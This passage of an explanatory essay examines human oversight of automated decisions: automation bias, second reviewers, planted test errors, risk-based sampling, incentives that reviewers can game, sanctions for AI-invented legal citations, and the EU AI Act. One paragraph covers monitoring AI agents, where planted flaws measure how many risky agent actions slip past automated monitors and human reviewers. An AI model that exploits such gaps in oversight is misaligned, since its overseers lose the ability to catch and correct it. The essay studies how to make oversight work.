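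Kupfer and colleagues note that the pairs in Skitka's second flight experiment were just as subject to automation bias as the students working alone. The students followed roughly half of the automated aid's wrong instructions. If two people had checked independently, and either could have stopped an error, a pair should have followed only about a quarter.

Such a result can also occur without loafing, because two careful people can miss the same error when the evidence for it is hard to find. Suppose neither reviewer can detect 15% of the tool's errors because they don't have the necessary document, and each misses about 6% of the rest. Each will miss about 20% overall, as before, but together they will still miss just over 15%. More effort would hardly help, but a reviewer with access to different records might.

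The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle" in its guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. The senior sign-off that Amazon reportedly considered would have worked this way. In parallel review, each person decides without knowing what the other thinks. This prevents the first decision from influencing the second, but it doesn't help with errors that both people find hard to see, and every case needs two full reviews.

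*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined an arrangement that takes less staff time because it treats the AI as one of the independent judges. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The study recombined more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest, and did not run a new trial.

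In all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Its advantage came from how it settled disagreements.

| When a person and the AI disagreed | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person who received the AI's advice switched to its answer | 34% | 20% |
| An independent second person sided with the AI | 71% | 53% |

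People who received the AI's advice usually kept their own answer, so they rejected much of its good advice and most of its bad advice. Independent tie-breakers confirmed the AI's good answers much more often, but they also sided with it in more than half of the disagreements where it was wrong, because people and the AI tend to find the same cases difficult.

The arrangement therefore let more of the AI's mistakes through while reducing mistakes overall. Compared with people who received advice, the arrangement was about 12 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more accurate when it was right. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. The gains would no longer outweigh the losses if each extra AI mistake let through did about three times as much harm as each mistake avoided. An insurer that wants to protect customers from wrong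 refusals can't assume that the most accurate procedure is also the safest for them.

It also needs more staff, because one person decides every case and a second had to break ties in 22% to 49% of them, depending on the dataset. With time for 150 full decisions a day, the insurer's five officers could handle only 101 to 123 files this way. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for tie-breaks. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, pairing a weak first judge with a strong tie-breaker beat giving the weak judge AI advice by 17 points. The arrangement can fail badly when people have little skill at the task. People alone were right only 51% of the time at spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and there the arrangement did worse than AI advice with an explanation in three comparisons.

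### Planted errors

Airport screeners face an extreme version of the problem of rare errors, since they may work for years without seeing a bomb. *Threat image projection* addresses this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags at unpredictable moments. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and the software then shows that it was a test and whether the screener passed.

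This makes threats more common, which should lead people to keep looking, and shows the employer how many threats each screener finds. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner supplied evidence for the first effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), a laboratory experiment with images resembling baggage. People missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The EDPS recommends threat image projection as a model for people who oversee automated decisions, but gives no figures on how many more real threats screeners find when it is used.

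The insurer's officers make 150 random checks a day, which turn up about three errors. If the insurer replaces 12 of the 150 files with files containing known errors, about one file in ten will contain an error, and each officer will meet about three errors a day, real or planted, instead of three a week. But the officers will check 12 fewer real files a day, a reduction of 8%. If they had been noticing 70% of the errors in the files they checked, they would have to notice at least 76% for the insurer to catch as many real errors as before.

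The higher error rate may also make officers override too readily. The paperwork mismatch described earlier multiplies the odds of an error by ten. With one error in ten files, it raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, so an officer might reasonably override. But among the real files, the mismatch raises the odds only to 10:49. An officer who relies on the rate inflated by planted errors will reject many correct recommendations. The insurer should therefore count wrongful overrides as well as missed errors, and encourage officers who see a mismatch to look for more evidence before they decide.

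Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement, since an employer normally does not know how many errors its reviewers miss. Each officer would receive about 50 a month. If she caught 40, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%, too wide a range to rank her against colleagues. If the five officers together caught 200 of their 250 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 75% to 85%. A month of planting can therefore show that a team's checking is inadequate, but identifying the weakest officer would take much longer.

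The measurement covers only the kinds of error that the insurer plants. In the Berlin experiments, people who had learned to question wrong diagnoses did not become better at noticing missed alarms. If every planted error is a renewed policy wrongly marked as lapsed, officers will learn to check the payment ledger, and their scores will rise even if they still miss reused photographs. They may also learn to recognise planted files from small oddities, or dismiss a real error as another test. The insurer also needs a reliable way to withdraw each planted refusal before it reaches a customer.

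In the test described earlier, Anthropic planted a dangerous command only once for each reviewer of AI output, so the test could not show whether repeated planting would make people more careful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes similar tests inside AI companies, where automated monitors now do most of the reviewing of AI agents' work and escalate suspicious actions to people. It recommends planting flaws and publishing the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss, along with the time from an agent's action to its correction. According to the paper, nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of those human reviewers.

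Testing both stages together matters because their failures add up. If the monitors escalate 90% of flaws and the human reviewers catch 70% of those, the monitors miss 10% of all flaws and the reviewers another 27%, so 37% escape. A company that published only its monitors' 90% success rate would make its safeguards look much better than they are.

### Choosing which files to check

When there isn't time to check everything, an employer can have reviewers check the files where an error is most likely. Suppose the tool attaches a confidence figure to each of its 400 daily recommendations, eight of which are wrong, and the officers check the 150 with the lowest confidence. The table shows the result for two tools, assuming that a full check always finds the error.

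| Tool's confidence | Files | Errors, if confidence is a good guide | Errors, if the tool is sure of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Medium | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 250 | 2 | 6 |
| **Errors found by checking low and medium** | | **6** | **2** |

The officers would find three errors by choosing at random. They find six with the first tool, at almost no extra cost, and two with the second. The second tool might give no warning of an error if, for example, a customer's bank transfer never reached its records. The policy would then appear to have lapsed, and nothing in the records would suggest otherwise.

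A tool can also rank files correctly but give confidence figures that are too high. Suppose the first tool gives 99.9% for the top group, 99.5% for the middle and 99% for the bottom. The officers will still check the right 150 files and find six errors. But a manager who believes the figures will expect only about 1.25 errors a day (250 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.005 + 50 × 0.01) when there are really eight, and may conclude that the team needs fewer officers. Deciding how many files to check requires accurate probabilities, even though a correct ranking is enough to decide which to check first.

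The insurer can protect itself by keeping some random checks. Suppose the officers check the 120 least confident files and 30 chosen at random from the other 280. With the first tool, they will find about 5.7 errors a day, slightly fewer than six. With the second, they will find about 2.4, slightly more than two. The main benefit is that the insurer can discover whether it has been sending its officers to the wrong files. Over 20 working days, the 600 random checks should turn up about six errors with the first tool and 13 or 14 with the second.

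The likely harm matters too. A file with an 8% chance of wrongly refusing £100 costs customers £8 on average, while one with a 0.8% chance of wrongly refusing £5,000 costs them £40, so the second file should be checked first even though it is a tenth as likely to contain an error. If 120 of the 400 recommendations are refusals, the officers could check every one and still have 30 checks left for payments. Most of the unchecked mistakes would then be overpayments, which cost the insurer money and so give it a reason to improve the tool.

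The EDPS recommends more frequent checks where the risk is high or the tool's output is uncertain, but it warns that sampling leaves some people unprotected. If reviewers check a sample of decisions only after they have taken effect, the harm may already have happened. Nobody may notice errors that affect people outside the sample, especially if the tool does badly on a small group. A sample large enough to estimate the overall error rate may contain only two or three people from that group.

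### Caseload caps and slower tools

Risk-based checking makes better use of 150 checks but doesn't increase their number. To guarantee a proper check of every file, the insurer has to hire the extra officers calculated earlier or give each officer fewer files. At 12 minutes a file, a reasonable cap would be 30 files per officer per day.

A cap protects the quality of each review and makes the shortage of reviewers visible. Without a cap, all 400 files go out each day with somebody's approval, and the insurer can claim that a person reviewed every case. The cap leaves 250 of those files without a reviewer, so a manager has to choose whether to hire people, delay the files, pay the claims unchecked, or issue the decisions automatically and disclose it. Issuing them automatically would leave customers no safer, but they would know that nobody had looked at their claim.

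Another option is to slow the tool to the pace of review, so that it produces 150 recommendations a day. This gives up much of the speed that the insurer bought it for. At the software company in the study by He and colleagues, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and preventing that by slowing the work would have meant giving up about half of the 2026 output. A company might accept that loss for its payment system but not for an internal tool that is easy to repair.

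The argument for caps rests more on arithmetic and evidence about workload than on trials of caps. A cap on the number of items would encourage people to make each item bigger, and changes at the software company had already been getting longer without a cap. A limit on expected review time would be harder to evade, but it would depend on honest estimates, and a manager with a backlog has a reason to estimate low.

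### The EDPS's measures

Most of the changes so far concern the design of a single task, but the EDPS also sets out what the whole organisation should do. It begins with four things a reviewer needs to be effective: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The first two depend heavily on the software, but the employer strongly influences the other two.

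Its organisational measures start with stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours. Employers should allow enough time for each review, with more for harder judgements. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, for example, takes less time than deciding whether the driver broke the law. Employers should treat oversight as a real safeguard, so that nobody fears the consequences of an override. When something goes wrong, they should look for causes in procedures and design before blaming the reviewer. They should also train reviewers with examples of the system's failures.

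The EDPS adds that outside auditors should regularly examine the reviewers as well as the technology. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the low override rate at the Polish job centres, that figure alone does not prove overreliance. To test for overreliance, an audit would have to compare a sample of the recommendations with evidence from other sources, or plant some wrong recommendations.

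More time will not help reviewers who have adopted the wrong aims, since they may check every file thoroughly and still approve wrong refusals. The guidance describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others with recommendations from an AI without that safeguard. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

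The guidance supports its measures mostly with examples of failed oversight, such as the Uber crash and the Polish job centres. These examples show what can go wrong without a measure, but not how many errors the measure would prevent. The guidance recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, although the flight experiment found no benefit from one. An organisation could adopt every measure and still have reviewers who miss most errors, and it would find out only by testing them.

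### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, proposed in 2022 that such testing come first. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these tools. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty tools look safe. Governments can adopt a tool they would otherwise have to reject, on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes, and then blame the official when she doesn't.

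Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. Under the usual approach, an agency meets its obligation by naming a reviewer, and critics have to prove that the reviewer is ineffective, often without access to the files.

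Planted errors could provide part of the evidence. Suppose the insurer had to satisfy a similar rule and planted 200 wrong refusals during a trial at normal speed. If its officers caught 60, their detection rate would be 30%, plus or minus about six points. The insurer could no longer claim that human review makes the tool safe, and would have to improve the tool, change the work or stop using the tool. It would need to run the test with the real caseload, because officers who catch 90% of errors at 30 files a day may catch very few at 80. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the tool, the staffing or the targets changed.

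The proposed testing takes time and expertise that a small council may not have, and it could delay a useful tool for months while officials continue to make worse decisions without it. A fair test would therefore compare the tool and its reviewers with the existing process. An agency could also make its own test too easy, so someone independent should choose the planted errors. These objections affect how much evidence to require, but they don't justify relying on a safeguard that the agency has never tested.

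### When review makes decisions worse

All these remedies assume that reviewers remove more errors than they introduce, which is not always true. Suppose the tool is right on 392 of 400 files and wrong on eight. A reviewer with time to examine them all catches 80% of the errors, or about six, but also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct recommendations, or about eight, so the total number of wrong decisions rises. In general, if a tool errs in a share *e* of cases, a reviewer who catches a share *s* of those errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct recommendations reduces the total only if *s* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). With a tool that is 98% accurate and a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors, *f* has to stay below about 1.6%.

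Medical trials suggest that this is a real possibility. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on written cases of kidney disease. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The AI seldom led clinicians to abandon a correct answer. The larger problem was underreliance, since they often failed to use a correct diagnosis that the AI could supply. In such a setting, a forcing design that made clinicians more sceptical could easily have lowered their scores.

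Delay can also harm the people review is meant to protect. A family with a flooded kitchen may prefer an answer today that is 98% likely to be right over a slightly more reliable one in three weeks. Hospitals face the same choice, with higher stakes, when a scan waits for a second reader.

These results weaken the case for human review less than they seem to, because a written case contains everything the AI needs to answer. In practice, the decisive fact may be missing from the record. The refusal of the burst-pipe claim was correct given the information the tool had, and a more accurate tool would have refused it too. A second opinion based on the same record can add little except the reviewer's own mistakes. If the officer instead checks the payment ledger each time the tool refuses a claim because the policy has lapsed, and overrides the refusal only when she finds a payment, she will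 catch this error and overturn hardly any correct refusals. The check takes her two minutes a file, so the five officers could together check 120 refusals a day in less than a fifth of their time.

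## Changing rewards and responsibility: bonuses, performance measures and liability

A two-minute check of the payment ledger prevents wrong refusals only if officers have a reason to do it. An employer can give them a reason by paying bonuses for independent work or by changing its performance measures. Courts and legislators can give them a reason by deciding who is liable when automated output that nobody checked causes harm.

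### Paying people to decide for themselves

Under the acceptance rule, a worker accepts a less accurate tool's answer when working the case out isn't worth the effort. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ (theta), for a worker who solves the case herself and gets it right. She then accepts the tool's answer only if:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

A bonus of λ/P_H makes the last term zero, so she accepts only when the tool is at least as accurate as she is. For the claims officer, who is right 95% of the time at an effort of 0.5, that bonus is about 0.53. This is slightly too high, because saving her effort is worth a small loss of accuracy. The employer with stakes of 100 wanted her to accept any tool that was at least 94.5% accurate, which would take a bonus of about 0.47.

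Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people recruited online, 60 for each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph came with an AI's answer and the AI's confidence in it. Participants could accept the answer with a click or solve the image themselves on a screen that no longer showed the AI's answer. People usually did better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on another ten, and about equally well on the rest.

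Every scheme paid at most £1.80. The standard scheme paid 6p for any correct answer. The second paid 3p, plus a 3p bonus if the participant had chosen to solve the image. The third also paid 3p, but its bonus was 6p and applied only to the half of the images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Standard pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
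| Participant chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.35 | 26.93 | 23.63 |
| Correct answers per session (approximate) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

The bonus on every image cut direct acceptance by about three-quarters, but accuracy fell slightly. Many participants seem to have clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the extra 3p, and some said so afterwards. Some answers that matched the AI's were honest, since a person and an AI that are both right will give the same answer. But this group finished at least as many images as the standard group, which would be surprising if its members had done much more of the work themselves.

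The targeted bonus did better. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% where people usually beat the AI, and from 81.4% to 87.1% where the AI was usually better. It fell slightly where the two were equal.

Holstein and colleagues report that these changes were statistically significant, using tests that gave some participants more weight than others. But overall accuracy changed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gain where people were better than the tool was a quarter of one. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary comparison would need a difference of more than a third of a standard deviation to reach significance at the usual level. Direct acceptance fell by far more than that. The experiment therefore shows clearly that bonuses change how often people accept the tool's answer directly, but only suggests that a targeted bonus improves their answers.

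However, participants offered the targeted bonus reported more mental effort and finished fewer images than the standard group. They gave about 0.9 fewer correct answers per session and about 0.9 fewer wrong ones. An employer would gain from this only if a wrong answer did more harm than a right answer did good. That is probably true of refused insurance claims, but the insurer would need more staff to process the same number of claims.

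The scheme also depends on the AI's confidence being lower in the cases it gets wrong. The tool would probably have had high confidence in the burst-pipe refusal, so a bonus limited to low-confidence files would have given the officer no extra reason to open the ledger.

### Measures that people can game

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why paying for one part of a job can damage the rest. In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If more effort on one task makes effort on another more burdensome, a reward for the measured task draws her away from the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured work is important and she would do some of it without extra pay, the employer may do best with a weak reward for the measured work, or a flat wage.

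Holstein's bonus on every image fits this model. The experimenters wanted careful judgement, but they could pay participants only for clicking "solve" and then answering correctly, which participants could do without much judgement.

Override rates have the same weakness. Suppose the insurer worries that its officers agree with the tool too often and tells them to override 5% of its recommendations. An officer with 80 files a day must override four. If the tool is wrong on 2% of files, only 1.6 of the 80 need overriding on average, so even an officer who found every error would have to reverse more than two correct recommendations a day. Finding errors also takes hours at 12 minutes a file, so an officer could meet the target faster by picking four files that look doubtful.

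An officer can just as easily meet a minimum time per file by leaving the file open while she answers the telephone. Counting how often officers open the ledger is closer to what the insurer wants, but people can open a record without taking it in, as some students did in the Berlin simulation.

Law firms have also begun to count AI use. Simpson (2025), in *UCL law school takes on 'AI slop' with assessment overhaul*, mentions that the British firm Shoosmiths offered its lawyers a £1 million bonus pot if they entered a million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot. A lawyer who splits one question into five prompts contributes five times as much to the target as a colleague who asks it once and then spends an hour reading the cases, though the bonus doesn't reward anyone for skipping a check.

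The share of planted errors that officers catch is harder to fake than any of these, because catching one requires the judgement the insurer wants. But an officer paid only for catches would gain by overriding everything suspicious, so the insurer would have to deduct pay for wrongful overrides. It could also keep both figures out of individual pay and use them to decide whether the team needs more time or training. Officers would then have less reason to learn to recognise the planted files.

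### Removing acceptance targets and asking for reasons

Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests removing a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour, which is cheaper than adding a bonus. For naviHealth, that would mean dropping the target, reported by STAT, of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast.

If an employer removed the target, staff might extend stays to avoid arguments with families, and unnecessary days in a nursing home cost money and can be bad for patients. The employer could control this by having a clinician compare a random sample of stays, including those that matched the forecast, with the medical notes. Employees would then be accountable for getting the length of stay right, regardless of whether it matched the forecast.

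Removing a target doesn't give officers a positive reason to check, since checking still takes effort. Asking them to explain their decisions can provide one, as long as accepting the software's recommendation requires as much explanation as rejecting it. Giving a one-minute reason for each of 80 files would take 80 minutes a day, enough time for nearly seven full checks. If the software instead picked eight files at random after the officer had decided them, and she spent five minutes explaining each, this would take 40 minutes. She wouldn't know beforehand which eight she would have to explain, so she would have some reason to look properly at all of them.

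The wording of the question matters too. An officer can answer "Why did you accept?" by repeating the tool's own reason, such as "policy lapsed", or by having a chatbot write something longer. If the form asks which record she compared with the recommendation and what it showed, she has to open the ledger or invent an entry that an auditor could easily disprove. The argument for equal reasons is based on these incentives rather than on trials. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, students who expected questions about their reasoning did not check significantly more than the others, but they faced no consequences for answering badly.

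### A fined partner and a spared firm

Courts impose stronger consequences, and they have seen many cases of lawyers filing invented citations. A lawyer who signs a brief is its reviewer and can check a citation by reading the case, which usually takes minutes. Filing an invented citation is therefore nearly always overreliance if the lawyer knew that AI had helped with the text.

In January 2026, a senior partner at Richards, Layton & Finger signed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case about legal costs in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The brief had been revised with the help of a generative AI tool. Five days later, the other side pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and legal propositions that the cited cases did not support. The partner admitted the next day that nobody had verified the AI's output, and attributed the failure to a paralegal's review.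 He filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks from the invented passages but kept their content. He then criticised the opposing lawyers for going to the court before discussing the errors with him.

In July, the judge, Lori Will, ordered both the partner and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them (*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026). She wrote that the duty to verify was "nondelegable", so a lawyer could not fulfil it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". The court's rules also make a firm jointly responsible for its partners' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances.

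On 13 November, she fined the partner $2,500, which he had to pay personally, but did not sanction the firm. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) sets out her reasons. The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in March 2023, set up a working group in 2024 and adopted a full policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. The partner, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had been piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it on the brief, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking them himself. Krebs (2026), in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*, likewise reports that the judge found a lack of care but chose not to penalise the firm.

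A good argument for this result is that a firm has a reason to write a sound policy before anything goes wrong if it expects the policy to protect it. The partner also controlled the choice of tool, the instructions to his staff and the signature. Most competent partners would presumably have made sure somebody read the cases, so the substitution test points to an individual cause.

But the ruling rewards firms for what a court can easily see, which is the multitask problem again. A firm can easily present a policy and an attendance list in an affidavit. A judge will find it harder to see whether the firm's deadlines leave time for checking or whether anything stops an unchecked brief from going out. The facts also cast doubt on the safeguards that protected the firm. The partner who filed the brief had completed several ethics programmes on generative AI and led internal training on it,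 so he must have known the risk better than most of his colleagues.

The failed citation check could also have had an organisational cause. In the July order, Will asked what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any corrections had reached the final brief. If the paralegal flagged the errors and nobody entered the changes, or if the paralegal had only an hour to check the whole brief, the firm's way of working contributed to the failure. The number of employees who had completed training has little bearing on whether such problems occurred. Before treating a firm's policy as exceptional, a court could ask for better evidence, such as an audit of citations in a random sample of the firm's recent filings.

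Another court that spring was less satisfied with a firm's explanation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) excerpts an Alabama ruling, *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, in which Judge Anna Manasco found that a lawyer had used AI to make false statements of law and then repeatedly misled the court. His former firm said it had no reason to know about this. Manasco noted that the firm paid for the AI and encouraged its lawyers to use it, but had not explained how it enforced any policy on responsible use.

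England's High Court had already gone further in addressing managers. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), it dealt with two cases together. In one, a very junior barrister had cited five judgments that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research, in which 18 of the 45 cited judgments were invented. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also held that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical and effective measures. The court would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

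Both *Leiske* and *Ayinde* make leaders' conduct relevant. In *Leiske*, the Delaware case, the firm used its policy and training as a defence. The English court in *Ayinde* warned that measures had to be effective, and a firm can't show that just by having them. But *Ayinde* did not penalise anyone for poor leadership, so its effect depends on how later courts use it.

### Whether fines make lawyers check

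A fine of $2,500 is a weak incentive by itself. Suppose that reading every authority in a brief takes a lawyer five unpaid hours that she could otherwise bill at $600 an hour, and that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented citation. Even if the court caught every invented citation, fines would cost her an average of $125 per brief, compared with $3,000 for checking. The rest of the incentive has to come from embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of professional discipline.

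Some lawyers aren't deterred even by much larger sums. *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania lawyer of nearly 40 years' standing who cited a made-up case after a court had already sanctioned him for citing others. He asked for a penalty of no more than $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, and said he had been rushing to meet a deadline. Judge Kai Scott replied that he could have asked for more time and would readily have got it, so on the changed-conditions test the shortage of time would explain little. A single repeat offender doesn't show that penalties fail in general, since lawyers who took the first warning seriously don't appear in such cases.

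Penalties can also fall on people who could not have checked the AI's work. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. According to The National Law Review (2026), he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed more invented cases despite warnings, Judge Katherine Failla entered judgment against his client. In October 2026, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the false citations. She had reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because he worked alone and had limited means.

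The client lost the case because of a lawyer's failure that it could hardly have detected. Paying the opponent is better targeted, because the opponent reads the brief anyway and has good reason to look for mistakes. It makes the lawyer more likely to be caught, which can deter as much as a larger fine. A $2,500 fine with a 20% chance of discovery costs the lawyer $500 on average. Raising the chance to 80% increases that average to $2,000, as would raising the fine to $10,000.

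Judges have also made allowances for circumstances. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge hearing a Delaware case, declined in August to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, citing his circumstances and his appreciation of how serious it was. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that another judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of three lawyers who had broken the rules over a brief. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. Sparing him allows for the fact that he had less chance to check it, but if courts always did this, lawyers might prefer to receive briefs late.

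The number of known cases has grown quickly. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has kept a database of court documents containing material invented by AI since 2023. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), published after a May ruling, gives a total of 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States and 59 from Britain.

Because this is a count rather than a rate, it can't show whether lawyers are becoming more careless or whether fines work. If courts record twice as many cases in a year when lawyers file three times as many AI-assisted briefs, the rate per AI-assisted brief has fallen by a third. If judges and opponents have also started looking harder, the true rate may have fallen further. The database depends on people sending in cases, so its coverage varies between countries. It also includes people who represent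 themselves and have no firm to train them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations whose systems are classed as high-risk before any mistake happens, whereas fines for false citations come afterwards. It distinguishes *providers*, which develop a system, from *deployers*, which use it in their work. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

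Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling reviewers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

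These duties probably would not apply to the burst-pipe tool, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims. A system that helps officials decide who gets public benefits would be on the list.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act is wrong to place the duty to raise awareness of automation bias on providers, or at least on providers alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the caseload, the training and much of what happens to a reviewer who overrides the system. For example, a software company could display a warning about automation bias to benefits officials whose manager gives them 80 files a day, and the Act's only explicit duty about that bias would fall on the company.

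Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as just a notification requirement. If they do, the cheapest way to comply will be one of the weakest remedies, since the word "Verify" on every screen did not help the students in Skitka's second flight experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that work, because it calls for effective oversight. They would also read the two articles together, so that deployers have to address the causes they control. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act sets no limit on caseloads, and a court might not infer one.

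Enforcement would be difficult even on their reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to prove from one wrong approval that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at the conditions of review, including time stamps. This evidence would be enough in an extreme case, such as when a reviewer spends 1.2 seconds on each file, but not when a reviewer spends four minutes and still misses the error.

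The right decision may also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which the provider of a hiring tool considers a result unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but with so few candidates the employer may reasonably judge the process fair. If the reviewer accepts the result, it is hard to say whether she relied too much on the tool.

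Planted errors would avoid both problems for decisions that have a clear answer, because the tester knows the answer and can count many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that European authorities will demand anything so expensive. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with what reduces overreliance.

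The Act could also encourage reviewers to rely too little on automated tools. A provider worried about breaching Article 14 might design its system to make reviewers doubt good recommendations, and the resulting wrongful overrides would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

The Act also exempts some systems on the high-risk list from these duties if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support people can still sway them, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgement in advance.

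European data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, may cover some cases that the AI Act does not. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated a computer-generated score as an automated decision where the lender's final choice depended decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under the AI Act. An employer whose reviewers sign whatever the tool recommends therefore can't assume that the signatures protect it.

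### Who takes the blame

Legal duties to put a person in charge of an automated system can also create someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame for the system's failure, which protects the system and its makers, even though the operator had only limited control over what it did.

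The prosecution of Uber's test driver is an obvious example, but a disputed one because she was streaming a television programme. The partner in *Leiske* fits the description badly because he chose the tool, could have read the cases, and had the authority to delay or rewrite the brief. The paralegal whose review he first blamed fits it better. Responsibility also moved downwards in a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. A lawyer who had filed a motion with false citations admitted wrongful reliance and dismissed her firm's junior attorney. The junior may have deserved it, but dismissing someone is also a quick way for a firm to show that it has acted.

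The usual reply to Elish is that people take less care when nobody can blame them. The acceptance rule supports this to some extent. The claims officer gains 5 from a right decision and loses 5 from a wrong one, so her stakes are 10 and she accepts answers from any tool that is at least 90% accurate. If her employer promised never to hold a mistake against her, her stakes would fall to 5 and her threshold to 85% (0.95 − 0.5/5). She would then accept a tool that was wrong three times as often as she was. The accountability experiments give the reply weaker support, because making people answerable reduced errors in some experiments and had no significant effect in others.

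Raising the penalty helps only if she has time to respond to it. If the penalty for a mistake were 15 instead of 5, her threshold would rise to 92.5%. The tool is 91% accurate, so she would want to work out every claim herself. At 12 minutes each, her 80 claims would take 16 hours, and she would have to miss her target or choose which claims to neglect. She would also have a stronger reason to hide her mistakes, which the insurer needs to know about to fix the tool.

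Lawyers may soon face penalties for not using AI as well as for failing to check its output. Steptoe, an American law firm, reports that a British legal taskforce has warned of possible liability for lawyers who decline to use AI at all. A lawyer who feared both kinds of claim would have good reason to use the tool and then read the cases it cites, provided her clients or firm paid for the reading.

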